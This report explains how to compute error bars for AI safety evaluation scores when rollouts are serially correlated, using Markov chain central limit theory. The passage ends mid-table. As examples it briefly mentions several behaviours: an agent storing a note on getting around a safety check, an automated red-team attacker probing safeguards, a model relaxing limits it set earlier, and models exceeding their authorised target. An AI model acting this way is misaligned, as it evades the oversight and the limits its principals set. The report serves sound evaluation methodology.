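# Confidence intervals for average safety scores when evaluation rollouts are correlated

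## What does the error bar on an average safety score claim?

A safety evaluation gives an AI model many test tasks and records how often it misbehaves. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final output. Each rollout gets a safety score, which here is 1 for a failure and 0 for safe behaviour. Evaluators usually publish the average of these scores, and some add an error bar, a range meant to show how far chance could have moved the average. The usual formula for the error bar holds when the rollouts do not affect one another. In many evaluations they do, for instance because an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, or because a tester chooses the next attack after seeing the result of the last one. Under certain conditions, the Markov chain central limit theorem gives an error bar for such cases, using a corrected variance that also counts how strongly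 scores at different points in the sequence vary together.

### The interval for independent rollouts

Take an invented evaluation of 1,000 rollouts with 50 failures. Write $Y_i$ for the score of rollout $i$ and $n$ for the number of rollouts. The average is

$$\bar Y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i = \frac{50}{1000} = 0.05.$$

The standard error is the standard deviation this average would show if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times. When scores are independent their variances simply add, so the average of $n$ scores has the variance of one score divided by $n$. A score that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. Putting the observed 0.05 in place of the unknown $p$ gives

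$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.0069.$$

Under the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around its expected value. A normal quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval is $0.05 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0069$. This is 5% plus or minus 1.35 percentage points, or 3.65% to 6.35%.

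The "95%" describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually does is the procedure's coverage, and an error bar is wrong here if its coverage is below the stated level.

Independence enters this derivation at a single step, the adding of variances. For any two scores,

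$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1 + Y_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_1) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2),$$

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. A thousand rollouts contain 499,500 pairs, so even very small covariances can add up to a lot.

### Three things the 5% could estimate

We can't assess an interval's coverage until we specify the quantity it should cover. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand, and this report calls it the target. A 5% average can estimate at least three targets, which may have different values.

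An evaluator may care only about the tasks in the evaluation. If the model fails task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the evaluator wants to estimate the plain average of the $p_i$ over those tasks. The measured score can still vary because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an abstract from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, attributes this variability to sampling methods, nondeterministic hardware, randomness in the environment, and the evaluation procedure.

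If an agent works through task after task without a reset, a suitable target is instead the long-run failure rate, which is the value the average approaches as the process continues indefinitely. If the evaluator plans to start the agent afresh many times, for a set number of rollouts each time, the target is the expected average over those runs. This average includes any effects specific to the early part of a run.

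Whether a score is meant to describe a fixed set of questions or a larger population affects the width of the error bar, even when every rollout is independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a "super-population" of possible questions. It splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's own randomness on each question. In Miller's worked case, with difficulty spread evenly between 0 and 1, these parts are 1/12 and 1/6. An evaluator who cares only about the questions in the test can drop the 1/12, which shrinks the standard error by about 18%. The usual interval includes both parts, so it is right for the larger population but a little too wide for the fixed set.

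### Where dependence comes from

The simplest case of correlation is several samples of one prompt. If a prompt is hard, ten attempts at it tend to fail together, and Miller warns that pooling them as if they were ten separate questions gives a wrong standard error. For example, in the influence operations test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, 160 conversations come from only sixteen scenarios, ten from each. The attempts within a scenario have no meaningful order, so the dependence is not serial. Whether the attempts are correlated also depends on what the average score is meant to estimate. Separate attempts at the same prompt are independent draws if the set of prompts is fixed, and become correlated only when the prompts stand in for others that the evaluator did not draw.

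Later turns in a conversation depend on earlier ones because the earlier text is part of their input. In the same card, a second Claude model plays the user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm over many turns. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation, which is an effect of turn order. Anthropic gives each conversation a single score, so the turns don't enter the average as separate, correlated data points. An evaluator who scored every turn and counted each as a separate data point would have to account for the correlation.

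Memory or an environment carried between rollouts also creates serial dependence, which can last indefinitely. An agent that writes itself a note in rollout 12 may still be reading it in rollout 900. A file it deleted or a setting it changed may also affect later rollouts, unless the evaluator restores everything before each task.

The remaining source of dependence is a tester who reacts to results. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests include an automated attacker, itself a language model, that can call the tested model up to 400 times. It learns which requests the safeguards blocked and can rewind to an earlier state to try something else. The results are serially dependent, and earlier results also determine which tests the model faces. The average may therefore not estimate any rate that the evaluator could have specified beforehand.

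### A Markov chain with a memory

A Markov chain models serial dependence as a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The transition rule gives these probabilities. The state can include as much as necessary, such as the context, the memory, the environment, the model version and even the tester's history.

In an invented example, the state is the agent's memory, which is either clean or contains a note describing a shortcut around a safety check. After each rollout, a clean memory gains the note with probability 1%, and a memory with the note loses it with probability 4%. The agent fails 2% of rollouts with a clean memory and 17% with the note. For simplicity, only the memory links one rollout to the next. In the long run, the agent has the note one fifth of the time, because at that share gains (1% of four fifths) equal losses (4%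 of one fifth). Its long-run failure rate is $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 17\% = 5\%$.

Now suppose every run starts with a clean memory. One run of 1,000 rollouts has an expected failure rate of 4.9%, close to the long-run figure. Fifty fresh runs of 20 rollouts with the same model, also 1,000 in total, have an expected failure rate of only 3.1%, since most of those runs end before the agent has written the note. An evaluator who used 3.1% to estimate the agent's failure rate in continuous use would underestimate it by more than a third, and no error bar would show this bias.

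A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change as the run goes on. The memory chain becomes stationary only after a few dozen rollouts, when the effect of the clean start has worn off. A run in which the developer replaces the model halfway is not stationary. A process is ergodic if all its behaviour occurs in the proper proportions within one long run, so that the run's average converges to the overall mean. The memory chain is ergodic because the note keeps coming and going. A process can be stationary without being ergodic. Suppose a coin toss at the start permanently fixes a configuration with a failure rate of either 2% or 8%. The mean across many runs is 5%, but the average of any single run converges to 2% or 8%.

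Autocovariance is the covariance between scores a given number of steps apart in the same run. Dividing it by the variance of one score gives the autocorrelation, which lies between −1 and 1. Once the memory chain has settled, the autocorrelation is about 0.07 between neighbouring rollouts and still about 0.03 between rollouts twenty apart, values few people would notice in a log of a thousand zeros and ones.

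### How evaluators compute error bars now

The commonly used formulas were derived for independent scores. In 2024, Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended that evaluators report the standard error from the central limit theorem with every average, and noted that Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, already had a built-in function for it. For groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, Miller proposed clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group but treat the groups as independent. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the one that assumes all questions are independent. On two other tests, the ratios were 1.88 and 1.10.

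Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the normal approximation fails on small test sets. For each of 100 true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, they simulated 200 sets of independent scores at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 scores) and counted how often the computed interval contained the true rate. With 100 scores, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. In a similar simulation with grouped questions, the simple and clustered intervals both fell short of their nominal coverage on small sets, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups reached it.

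Their 92.5% is an average over all success rates, but safety evaluators mostly work with low failure rates. If the true failure rate is 5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it about 88% of the time with 100 independent rollouts and about 94% with 1,000, by a direct binomial calculation. Coverage falls short because a sample that happens to have few failures also has a small standard error, so the interval is shortest when the observed failure rate is too low. With zero failures, its width is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which at the 95% level includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from the candidate rate. For 50 failures in 1,000 rollouts, the Wilson interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5%, close to the simple interval. For no failures in 100, it runs from 0 to 3.7%.

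Recent publications by developers show both problems at rates near 0% or 100%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, with no interval given for either figure. How reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of cases. With 100 independent cases, a true rate of 3% would be compatible with it. Anthropic attaches a ± to most of its safety rates, but gives 0% without one for Fable 5.1's refusals of harmless requests when the model runs without a system prompt. For child safety, it reports a harmless-response rate of 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends past 100%.

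It is also not always clear what the ± means. Anthropic's main result for harmful requests is 94.67% (± 0.73%), and the caption defines the percentage but not the ±. A chart about a different behaviour in the same card labels its error bars as 95% confidence intervals. The simple formula implies about 950 independent prompts if the 0.73 is one standard error, and about 3,600 if it is the half-width of a 95% interval. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that AI companies that draw error bars mostly plot one standard error either side, often without a label. Such a bar has only about 68% coverage, but readers tend to treat it as almost certain to contain the true value. The one exception Arawjo came across was the evaluation group METR, which labels its 95% intervals.

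Better labels and Wilson intervals would fix much of this, but they don't account for dependence between rollouts. The small-sample error shrinks as rollouts accumulate, but the error from ignoring correlation may not shrink, because more rollouts from the same process also add more correlated pairs. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a library that computes Wilson intervals for independent scores and, for repeated samples of one question, an interval that resamples whole groups at a time. Resampling groups works when there are many of them and they don't influence one another. An agent that keeps its memory through 1,000 rollouts produces only one group, so there is nothing to resample, and the library has no method for scores that depend on their order.

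## How much does serial correlation widen the interval?

When all the scores belong to one group, the evaluator has to account for the covariances between them. Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, traces the arithmetic for this back to at least 1935, and much of the early work came from fields like meteorology, where successive measurements are rarely independent. Telecommunications engineers later had a very similar problem, because each bit sent over a line arrives right or wrong and the errors tend to come in bursts. Crow and Miles (1977), in *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions*, expected error bars based on independence to be too short for such lines, and derived longer ones from a two-state Markov chain.

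### Adding up the covariances

The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of every score with every score, itself included. For $n$ scores these fill a square grid with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The diagonal holds the $n$ variances. If the run is stationary, the covariance of two scores depends only on how many steps apart they are, so we can write $\gamma_k$ for the autocovariance at $k$ steps (lag $k$) and $\gamma_0$ for the variance of one score. A run has $n-k$ pairs of scores that are $k$ steps apart, and each pair appears twice in the grid. Therefore

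$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\Big) = n\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,\gamma_k .$$

The variance of the average is this divided by $n^2$. Multiplying that by $n$ gives a quantity that we can compare directly with the variance of one score:

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\gamma_k .$$

The formula is exact for a stationary run of any length and doesn't assume that the scores form a Markov chain or are normally distributed. If the scores are independent, every $\gamma_k$ beyond $\gamma_0$ is zero and the formula reduces to the usual variance. The weight $1-k/n$ appears because fewer pairs of rollouts are separated by longer gaps. A run of 1,000 rollouts has 999 pairs of neighbours but only one pair 999 steps apart.

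### The long-run variance

As the run gets longer, the weight on any fixed lag approaches 1. If the autocovariances are summable, meaning that their absolute values add up to a finite total, the whole expression approaches

$$\sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance, so the corrected standard error is $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$. The 95% interval is again the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval also requires the average to be approximately normally distributed. *On the Markov Chain Central Limit Theorem* (Jones, 2008) shows that this holds for several classes of Markov chain, whatever state they start in.

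Without summability, there may be no finite $\sigma^2$ to put in the formula. In the earlier example, a coin toss fixes the failure rate at 2% or 8% for the whole run. Either rate is 3 percentage points from the overall mean, so the autocovariance is $0.03^2 = 0.0009$ at every lag. The standard error of the average therefore can't fall below 3 percentage points, however many scores are averaged.

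The sum of the autocovariances can grow without limit even if they shrink to zero, as it does when they shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The average still converges in that case, but its standard error falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rollouts instead of four.

Rosenthal (2007), in *Notes About Markov Chain CLTs*, proves that for ergodic chains that look statistically the same forwards and backwards, the limit of $n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)$ always equals the sum of autocovariances, although both may be infinite. They can be infinite if, for example, the chain can enter states it hardly ever leaves, with no upper bound on how long it stays. They are finite if the chain has finitely many states, can get from each state to any other, and isn't locked into a fixed cycle, because the autocovariances then shrink at least geometrically. For an agent with a large memory,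 however, they may shrink so slowly that $n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)$ is still far from its limit after 1,000 rollouts.

### A two-state chain in full

The simplest useful case is a chain whose state is the score itself. After a safe rollout the next one fails with probability $a$, and after a failure the next one is safe with probability $b$. In the long run, moves from safe to unsafe must balance moves back, so $(1-p)a = pb$ and the failure rate is

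$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Let $q_k$ be the probability of a failure $k$ rollouts after a failure. Either the chain was in failure one step earlier and stayed there, or it was safe and moved:

$$q_{k+1} = (1-b)\,q_k + a\,(1-q_k) = a + r\,q_k, \qquad r = 1-a-b .$$

The failure rate satisfies the same equation, $p = a + rp$. Subtracting one from the other gives $q_{k+1}-p = r\,(q_k-p)$, so each step multiplies the excess over the base rate by $r$. Since $q_0 = 1$, we have $q_k = p + (1-p)r^k$. The autocovariance is the probability that both scores are 1, minus $p^2$:

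$$\gamma_k = p\,q_k - p^2 = p(1-p)\,r^k .$$

The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is therefore $r^k$. Muia and Longla (2024), in *A Point on Discrete versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains*, get the same joint probabilities by way of the chain's transition matrix. The powers of $r$ form a geometric series with sum $r/(1-r)$, so

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)\Big(1+\frac{2r}{1-r}\Big) = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

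If $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.38$ (invented numbers, like the rest of this example), the failure rate is $0.02/0.40 = 5\%$ and $r = 0.6$. After a failure, the chance of another is 62% on the next rollout, 39% on the second, 26% on the third and 5.6% on the tenth. The variance of one score is 0.0475, as before, but the factor $(1+r)/(1-r)$ is $1.6/0.4 = 4$, so the long-run variance is 0.19. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.19/1000} \approx 0.0138$. The interval around 5% widens from plus or minus 1.35 points to plus or minus 2.70 points, or 2.3% to 7.7%.

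The interval widens because failures cluster in bursts. With independent rollouts, 50 failures in 1,000 would form about 47 separate bursts, nearly all of length one. In this chain they form about 19, with an average length of 2.6. The evaluator has therefore seen the agent fail on only about 19 separate occasions, and their varying lengths add further noise to the total.

A factor of 4 is the limiting value. The exact factor for a run of $n$ rollouts, which Crow and Miles give in a slightly different form, is

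$$\frac{1+r}{1-r} - \frac{2r\,(1-r^n)}{n\,(1-r)^2}.$$

At $r = 0.6$, serial correlation multiplies the variance of the average score by 3.99 for 1,000 rollouts and by about 3.6 for 20, so using the limit of 4 makes little difference except in very short runs.

Mizera, Pang and Yuan (2015), in *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)*, write the long-run variance as $ab(2-a-b)/(a+b)^3$, which is the same quantity, and rearrange it to work out how long a simulation should run. In our example, an evaluator needs 4,000 rollouts to recover the original precision of 1.35 points.

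### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would give the average the same variance. Writing $\rho_k = \gamma_k/\gamma_0$ for the autocorrelation at lag $k$,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(1-k/n)\,\rho_k}.$$

In the two-state example, the effective sample size is about $1000/4 = 250$. Stan's *Effective sample size*, a manual page for a Bayesian statistics program, describes a separate calculation for each parameter. A safety evaluator should likewise calculate it separately for each score, because the same run may provide as much information as 250 independent rollouts about sabotage and nearly 1,000 about needless refusals.

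Scoring the same behaviour more often doesn't narrow the interval much. Zięba considers an instrument that samples a process at ever shorter intervals over a fixed total time $T$. If the autocorrelation decays exponentially, falling to 37% after a correlation time $T_0$, the effective number of observations can't exceed about $T/(2T_0)$. In one of Zięba's examples, the measurement lasts 286 seconds and the correlation time is 239 milliseconds, so the limit is about 600 however many readings the instrument takes. By the same formula, if an agent works for eight hours and its safety scores have a correlation time of ten minutes, the session is equivalent to at most about 24 independent scores, whether a monitor checks the agent every minute or every second.

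Throwing rollouts away until the rest look independent loses information. If the evaluator in our example keeps every tenth rollout, the autocorrelation between neighbours drops from 0.6 to 0.006 and the ordinary formula becomes almost exactly right. But the 100 remaining rollouts give only as much information about the average as 99 independent ones, while the full run gave as much as 250. Stan's manual gives saving memory as the only reason for such thinning.

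### What happens to coverage

A 95% interval that ignores correlation extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the average score. If the true variance of that average is $F$ times the estimate, the interval extends only $1.96/\sqrt{F}$ true standard errors each way. With $F = 4$, this is 0.98 standard errors, and if the average is normally distributed, the interval contains the true mean about 67% of the time instead of 95%.

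The table gives the same calculation for other values of $r$ in the two-state chain. The half-widths are for 1,000 rollouts and a failure rate of 5%.

| $r$ | Variance factor | Effective size of 1,000 rollouts | Corrected half-width (points) | Coverage of uncorrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.54 | 1,857 | impossible at 5% | 99.2% |
| −0.05 | 0.90 | 1,105 | 1.28 | 96.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.35 | 95.0% |
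| 0.1 | 1.22 | 818 | 1.49 | 92.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 538 | 1.84 | 85.0% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 250 | 2.70 | 67.3% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 111 | 4.05 | 48.6% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53 | 5.89 | 34.7% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 26 | 8.44 | 24.6% |

More data won't make the interval wide enough, because the standard error that assumes independence and the correct one both shrink with the square root of $n$, so their ratio approaches a constant. Coverage gets worse before the ratio levels off, because longer series include pairs of observations at longer lags. Halkos and Kevork (2006), in *Estimating population means in covariance stationary process*, calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for normally distributed time series. In the most strongly correlated case in their tables, coverage falls from 65% with 5 observations to 34% with 500.

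The percentages in the table assume that the average is normally distributed, and at a 5% failure rate I would not trust the bottom rows. When $r = 0.95$, 1,000 rollouts contain only two or three bursts of failures on average, which is too few for any formula that uses the normal multiplier of 1.96 to work well.

The corrected interval has a small-sample problem because it behaves like an interval from 250 rollouts, not 1,000. With 250 independent rollouts and a true rate of 5%, the simple 95% interval contains the true rate about 93% of the time. Using 250 instead of 1,000 in the Wilson formula gives 2.9% to 8.4%, which is a reasonable stopgap, but the derivation above doesn't justify it. Better-justified methods exist for short binary sequences. *Approximate confidence intervals for the parameters of a stationary binary Markov chain* reports that likelihood-ratio intervals have error rates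 closer to the stated level than the intervals Crow proposed in 1979.

Runs without a single failure need separate treatment because they contain no information about how failures cluster. Crow and Miles show how much the upper limit on the error rate then depends on the assumed probability that one error follows another. For 50 transmissions without an error, the 95% upper limit is 5.8% under independence, 7.6% if that probability is 30%, and 21.5% if it is 80%. For 1,000 rollouts without a failure and the 62% probability from our example, the same formula gives an upper limit of 0.78%, compared with 0.30% under independence. An evaluator who reports zero failures from an agent with a persistent memory is therefore relying on an assumption about clustering that can't be checked with data from that run.

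### Negative correlation

If a failure makes the next one less likely, the covariances are negative. This could happen if an agent receives a warning after each failure and is careful for a while. The effective sample size then exceeds the number of rollouts, and the uncorrected interval is wider than necessary.

Negative correlation narrows the interval only slightly when failures are rare. Crow and Miles point out that the probability of a repeat can't go below zero, so in the two-state chain $r$ can't go below $-p/(1-p)$. At a failure rate of 5%, the limit is −0.053, which is reached when a failure never directly follows another. The variance factor is then 0.90, and the interval shrinks by only 5%. An $r$ of −0.3 requires a failure rate of at least 23%. Larger reductions at low failure rates are possible only if each failure makes others less likely over many rollouts, as with an agent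 that fails exactly once in every twenty.

Positive correlation has no such limit. Crow and Miles analyse a telephone data set in which only 38 of the first 20,000 transmissions were errors (0.19%), yet about 34% of errors were directly followed by another, which is enough to double the variance.

### When the lag-1 shortcut fails

The two-state chain suggests a quick correction, which is to measure the correlation $r$ between neighbouring scores and use $n(1-r)/(1+r)$ as the effective sample size. This is right if the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $r^k$. Zięba derives the formula as an approximation for one model, the first-order autoregressive process, and gives a counterexample in which each observation is the average of the latest five in a series of independent numbers. Neighbouring observations then have a correlation of 0.8, for which the formula gives a variance factor of 9. But the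 correlation falls to zero by the fifth lag, and the true factor is 5.

That error makes the interval too wide. A more dangerous one goes the other way, as in the earlier memory chain (17% failures with the note, 2% without it, and the note present one fifth of the time). The autocorrelation of the memory itself is $0.95^k$, and two scores covary only through the memory, so

$$\gamma_k = (0.17-0.02)^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.95^k = 0.0036 \times 0.95^k .$$

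Dividing the covariance between neighbours by the variance of one score, 0.0475, gives an autocorrelation of 0.072. Most of the variation in a score is chance within the rollout, which lowers the correlation at every lag but doesn't make it decay faster. The autocorrelations sum to 1.44 over all lags, so the variance factor is $1 + 2 \times 1.44 = 3.88$, almost as large as in the example with $r = 0.6$. The shortcut gives 1.16. An evaluator who used it would report plus or minus 1.45 points instead of the correct 2.66. The nominal 95% interval would then have about 72% coverage, barely better than the 68% with no correction.

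The autocorrelations in Halkos and Kevork's time series have the same shape. One parameter sets the value at lag 1, and another, $\phi$, sets how fast the autocorrelations decay after that. The factor is then $1 + 2\rho_1/(1-\phi)$, which can be large even when $\rho_1$ is small if $\phi$ is close to 1.

The shortcut fails because the scores alone are not a Markov chain, even though the memory is. If the last rollout was safe but the one before it failed, the agent is more likely to have the note than if both were safe, so the older score still helps predict the next one. Mizera and colleagues point out that sorting a chain's states into two groups usually destroys the Markov property. The method they revive deals with this by keeping only every $k$-th observation, with $k$ large enough for the dependence to fade. For the memory chain, $k$ would have to be around 60, which leaves about 17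 scores out of 1,000.

The memory chain is the same model that Elliott proposed in 1963 for errors on telephone lines. Crow and Miles describe it as an extension of Gilbert's 1960 model, in which a line switches between a good state with no errors and a bad state with some. Elliott's version allows errors in both states. In our example, about half of the extra variance comes from pairs of rollouts more than 13 steps apart, even though the autocorrelation at each of those distances is below 0.04.

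## When does the central limit theorem hold for dependent rollouts?

The corrected interval requires a finite long-run variance and an average score that is approximately normal. Summing the covariances gives the variance but does not establish normality, and some stationary sequences of bounded scores have averages that never become approximately normal. *The central limit theorem for stationary Markov processes* (Gordin and Lifšic, 1978) gives a condition that rules out such sequences and allows normality to be proved in a few lines.

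### Expected excess failures

Let $X_i$ be the state at rollout $i$, defined so that it includes the score $Y_i$. The centred score is $f(X_i) = Y_i - p$, where $p$ is the long-run failure rate. For any function $h$ of the state, write $Ph(x)$ for the average of $h$ over the next state when the present state is $x$:

$$Ph(x) = E[\,h(X_{i+1}) \mid X_i = x\,].$$

So $Pf$ is the predicted centred score one rollout ahead, and $P^k f$ (the averaging repeated $k$ times) is the prediction $k$ rollouts ahead.

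The 1978 condition is that the equation

$$f = h - Ph$$

has a solution $h$ that is square-integrable, meaning that $h^2$ has a finite mean when the chain is in equilibrium. Write $\lVert g\rVert^2$ for the equilibrium mean of $g^2$. If the chain is stationary and ergodic and such an $h$ exists, then $\sqrt n(\bar Y - p)$ converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - \lVert Ph\rVert^2,$$

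as Gordin and Holzmann (2004) state it in *The Central Limit Theorem for Stationary Markov Chains Under Invariant Splittings*.

Probabilists call $f = h - Ph$ Poisson's equation. If the predictions shrink to zero fast enough, its solution is the sum $h = f + Pf + P^2f + \dots$. Here $h$ is the expected number of failures beyond the usual $p$ per rollout, given the present state and counting from the present rollout onward.

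In the two-state chain, each step multiplies the excess over the base rate by $r$, so $Pf = rf$ and $h = f/(1-r)$. With $r = 0.6$, a failure now means 2.5 more failures in total than a safe rollout now. The variance formula gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-r^2}{(1-r)^2}\,p(1-p) = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

the same as the sum of the autocovariances.

The equation also works when the scores alone are not a Markov chain. In the memory chain, let $m$ be the failure probability given the present memory, which is 2% if the memory is clean and 17% if it contains the note. The prediction $k$ rollouts ahead is $0.95^k(m-p)$, and adding these up gives $h = (Y-m) + 20(m-p)$. An agent with the note should therefore, on average, have $20 \times 0.15 = 3$ more failures over the rest of a long run than an agent without it. The difference between $\lVert h\rVert^2 = 1.4839$ and $\lVert Ph\rVert^2 = 1.2996$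 is 0.1843, which is 3.88 times the variance of one score, the same factor as before.

### Why the average is normal

Put $h - Ph$ in place of $f$ in the sum of centred scores, and shift the index of the $h$ terms by one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(X_{i+1}) - Ph(X_i)\big] + h(X_1) - h(X_{n+1}).$$

The term in square brackets, which we call $D_{i+1}$, is the change in the expected excess when the evaluator learns the next state. In the memory chain, the arrival of the note changes it by about three failures, and most other changes are small. Given everything up to rollout $i$, the expected value of $h(X_{i+1})$ is $Ph(X_i)$, so the expected value of $D_{i+1}$ is zero. A term with this property is called a martingale difference.

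Martingale differences can depend on one another, but they are uncorrelated. For $i<j$, $D_i$ is already fixed before $D_j$ occurs, and $D_j$ has mean zero given everything before it, so $E[D_iD_j] = 0$. Their variances therefore add, as they do for independent scores. Given the present state, the variance of each difference is the mean of the square of $h$ at the next state minus the square of its mean. Averaging over the present state gives $\lVert h\rVert^2 - \lVert Ph\rVert^2$.

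The leftover difference, $h(X_1) - h(X_{n+1})$, has a root mean square of at most $2\lVert h\rVert$ for any run length $n$, so after division by $\sqrt n$ it tends to zero as $n$ grows. The rest is a sum of stationary, ergodic martingale differences, for which Billingsley proved a central limit theorem in 1961.

That last step needs ergodicity so that the average of the $D_i^2$ along a single run converges to a fixed number. In the earlier coin-toss example, the argument fails before that step because the equation has no solution. Within either configuration, $h - Ph$ averages zero in equilibrium, but $f$ averages plus or minus 3 percentage points.

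The limiting variance can also be zero. If an agent fails exactly once in every twenty rollouts, in a fixed cycle, the current state determines the next, so every $D_i$ is zero. The error then comes only from the leftover terms and shrinks like $1/n$.

### Weaker conditions on the predictions

Before the 1978 note, Gordin (1969), in *On the central limit theorem for stationary processes*, had already used this method to approximate the sums of a general stationary process by sums of martingale differences. One version of his condition is that the norms $\lVert P^kf\rVert$ have a finite sum over all $k$. This norm is the root-mean-square size of the predicted excess $k$ rollouts ahead, and in the memory chain it is 6 percentage points times $0.95^k$. Under this condition, the series for $h$ converges, so Poisson's equation has a solution. For bounded scores, Gordin's theorem requires only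 that the mean absolute values of the predicted excesses have a finite sum, which is easier to satisfy because a mean absolute value never exceeds the root mean square.

In 1981 Gordin and Lifšic published a different condition, which writers should not confuse with the one from 1978. As Dedecker and Merlevède (2025) write it in *Some remarks on Gordin-Lifšic's condition for martingale approximations*, it is

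$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\lVert P^kf\rVert^2 < \infty .$$

Predictions that shrink like $1/k$ satisfy this condition, even though the sum of their norms is infinite. But the 1981 theorem also requires $P$ to be a normal operator (unrelated to the normal distribution). The adjoint of $P$, written $P^*$, averages over the previous state instead of the next one. $P$ is normal if $PP^* = P^*P$, meaning that a step forward followed by a step back leads to the same distribution as a step back followed by a step forward.

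Every reversible chain is normal. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, define a chain as reversible if, in equilibrium, moves from $x$ to $y$ are as frequent as moves from $y$ to $x$. The two-state chain and the memory chain are both reversible. The chain for an agent that keeps a complete transcript is not normal, because its present state determines its previous one. A step forward and then back always returns to the same state, so $PP^* = I$, but a step back and then forward usually leads to a different state. Gordin and Holzmann use chains with $PP^* = I$ as examples that are very far from normal.

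Without normality, the 1981 condition is not enough. Dedecker and Merlevède cite a counterexample that Dedecker published in 2015. It is a linear process, in which each score is a weighted sum of current and past independent random shocks, with weights $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$. For such a process, the 1981 condition requires only that the sum of $i\,a_i^2$ be finite. But the total of $n$ scores behaves like the total of $n$ shocks multiplied by $a_0 + \dots + a_n$. If $a_i = 1/(i\ln i)$ from $i=2$ on, the condition holds but the weights have an infinite sum, so $\sqrt n$ times the error of the average grows without limit.

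The sum of the weights grows extremely slowly, reaching about 2.7 after 1,000 terms and 3.4 after a million. The scores in this example are also unbounded, unlike safety scores. Dedecker and Merlevède also describe a process that satisfies the condition and whose $n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)$ converges to 1, but the distribution of the standardised average does not converge. In that case, an evaluator could estimate the variance perfectly and still have no justification for the multiplier 1.96. Volný (2009), in *Martingale Approximation and Optimality of Some Conditions for the Central Limit Theorem*, found the same kind of failure under a closely related condition, with the standardised sums approaching different distributions along different sequences of run lengths.

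Maxwell and Woodroofe (2000), in *Central Limit Theorems for Additive Functionals of Markov Chains*, removed the need for normality. Let $V_nf = f + Pf + \dots + P^{n-1}f$ be the excess expected over the next $n$ rollouts. Their condition is

$$\sum_{n\ge1} n^{-3/2}\,\lVert V_nf\rVert < \infty ,$$

which allows the expected excess to keep growing with $n$, at a rate somewhat below $\sqrt n$. Poisson's equation may then have no square-integrable solution, so they solve $(1+\varepsilon)h = Ph + f$ instead. This discounts distant failures and always has a solution. They then show that the martingale differences built from it converge as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

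The theorem is close to the best possible. The central limit theorem holds when $\lVert V_nf\rVert$ grows like $\sqrt n/(\log n)^q$ with $q > 1$, but Volný constructs a process where $\lVert V_nf\rVert$ is smaller than $\sqrt n/\log n$ in the limit and the central limit theorem fails. Maxwell and Woodroofe also show that the 1981 sum works for any stationary ergodic chain if each term is multiplied by $(\log k)^{1+\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$. Dedecker's counterexample shows that multiplying by $\log k$ is not enough.

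For predictions that shrink like a power of $k$, these logarithms make no difference:

| Condition | What must be finite | Restriction on $P$ | Sufficient if $\lVert P^kf\rVert$ shrinks like $k^{-s}$ with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordin, 1969 | sum of $\lVert P^kf\rVert$ | none | $s>1$ |
| Gordin and Lifšic, 1978 | $\lVert h\rVert$, where $f=h-Ph$ | none | $s>1$ |
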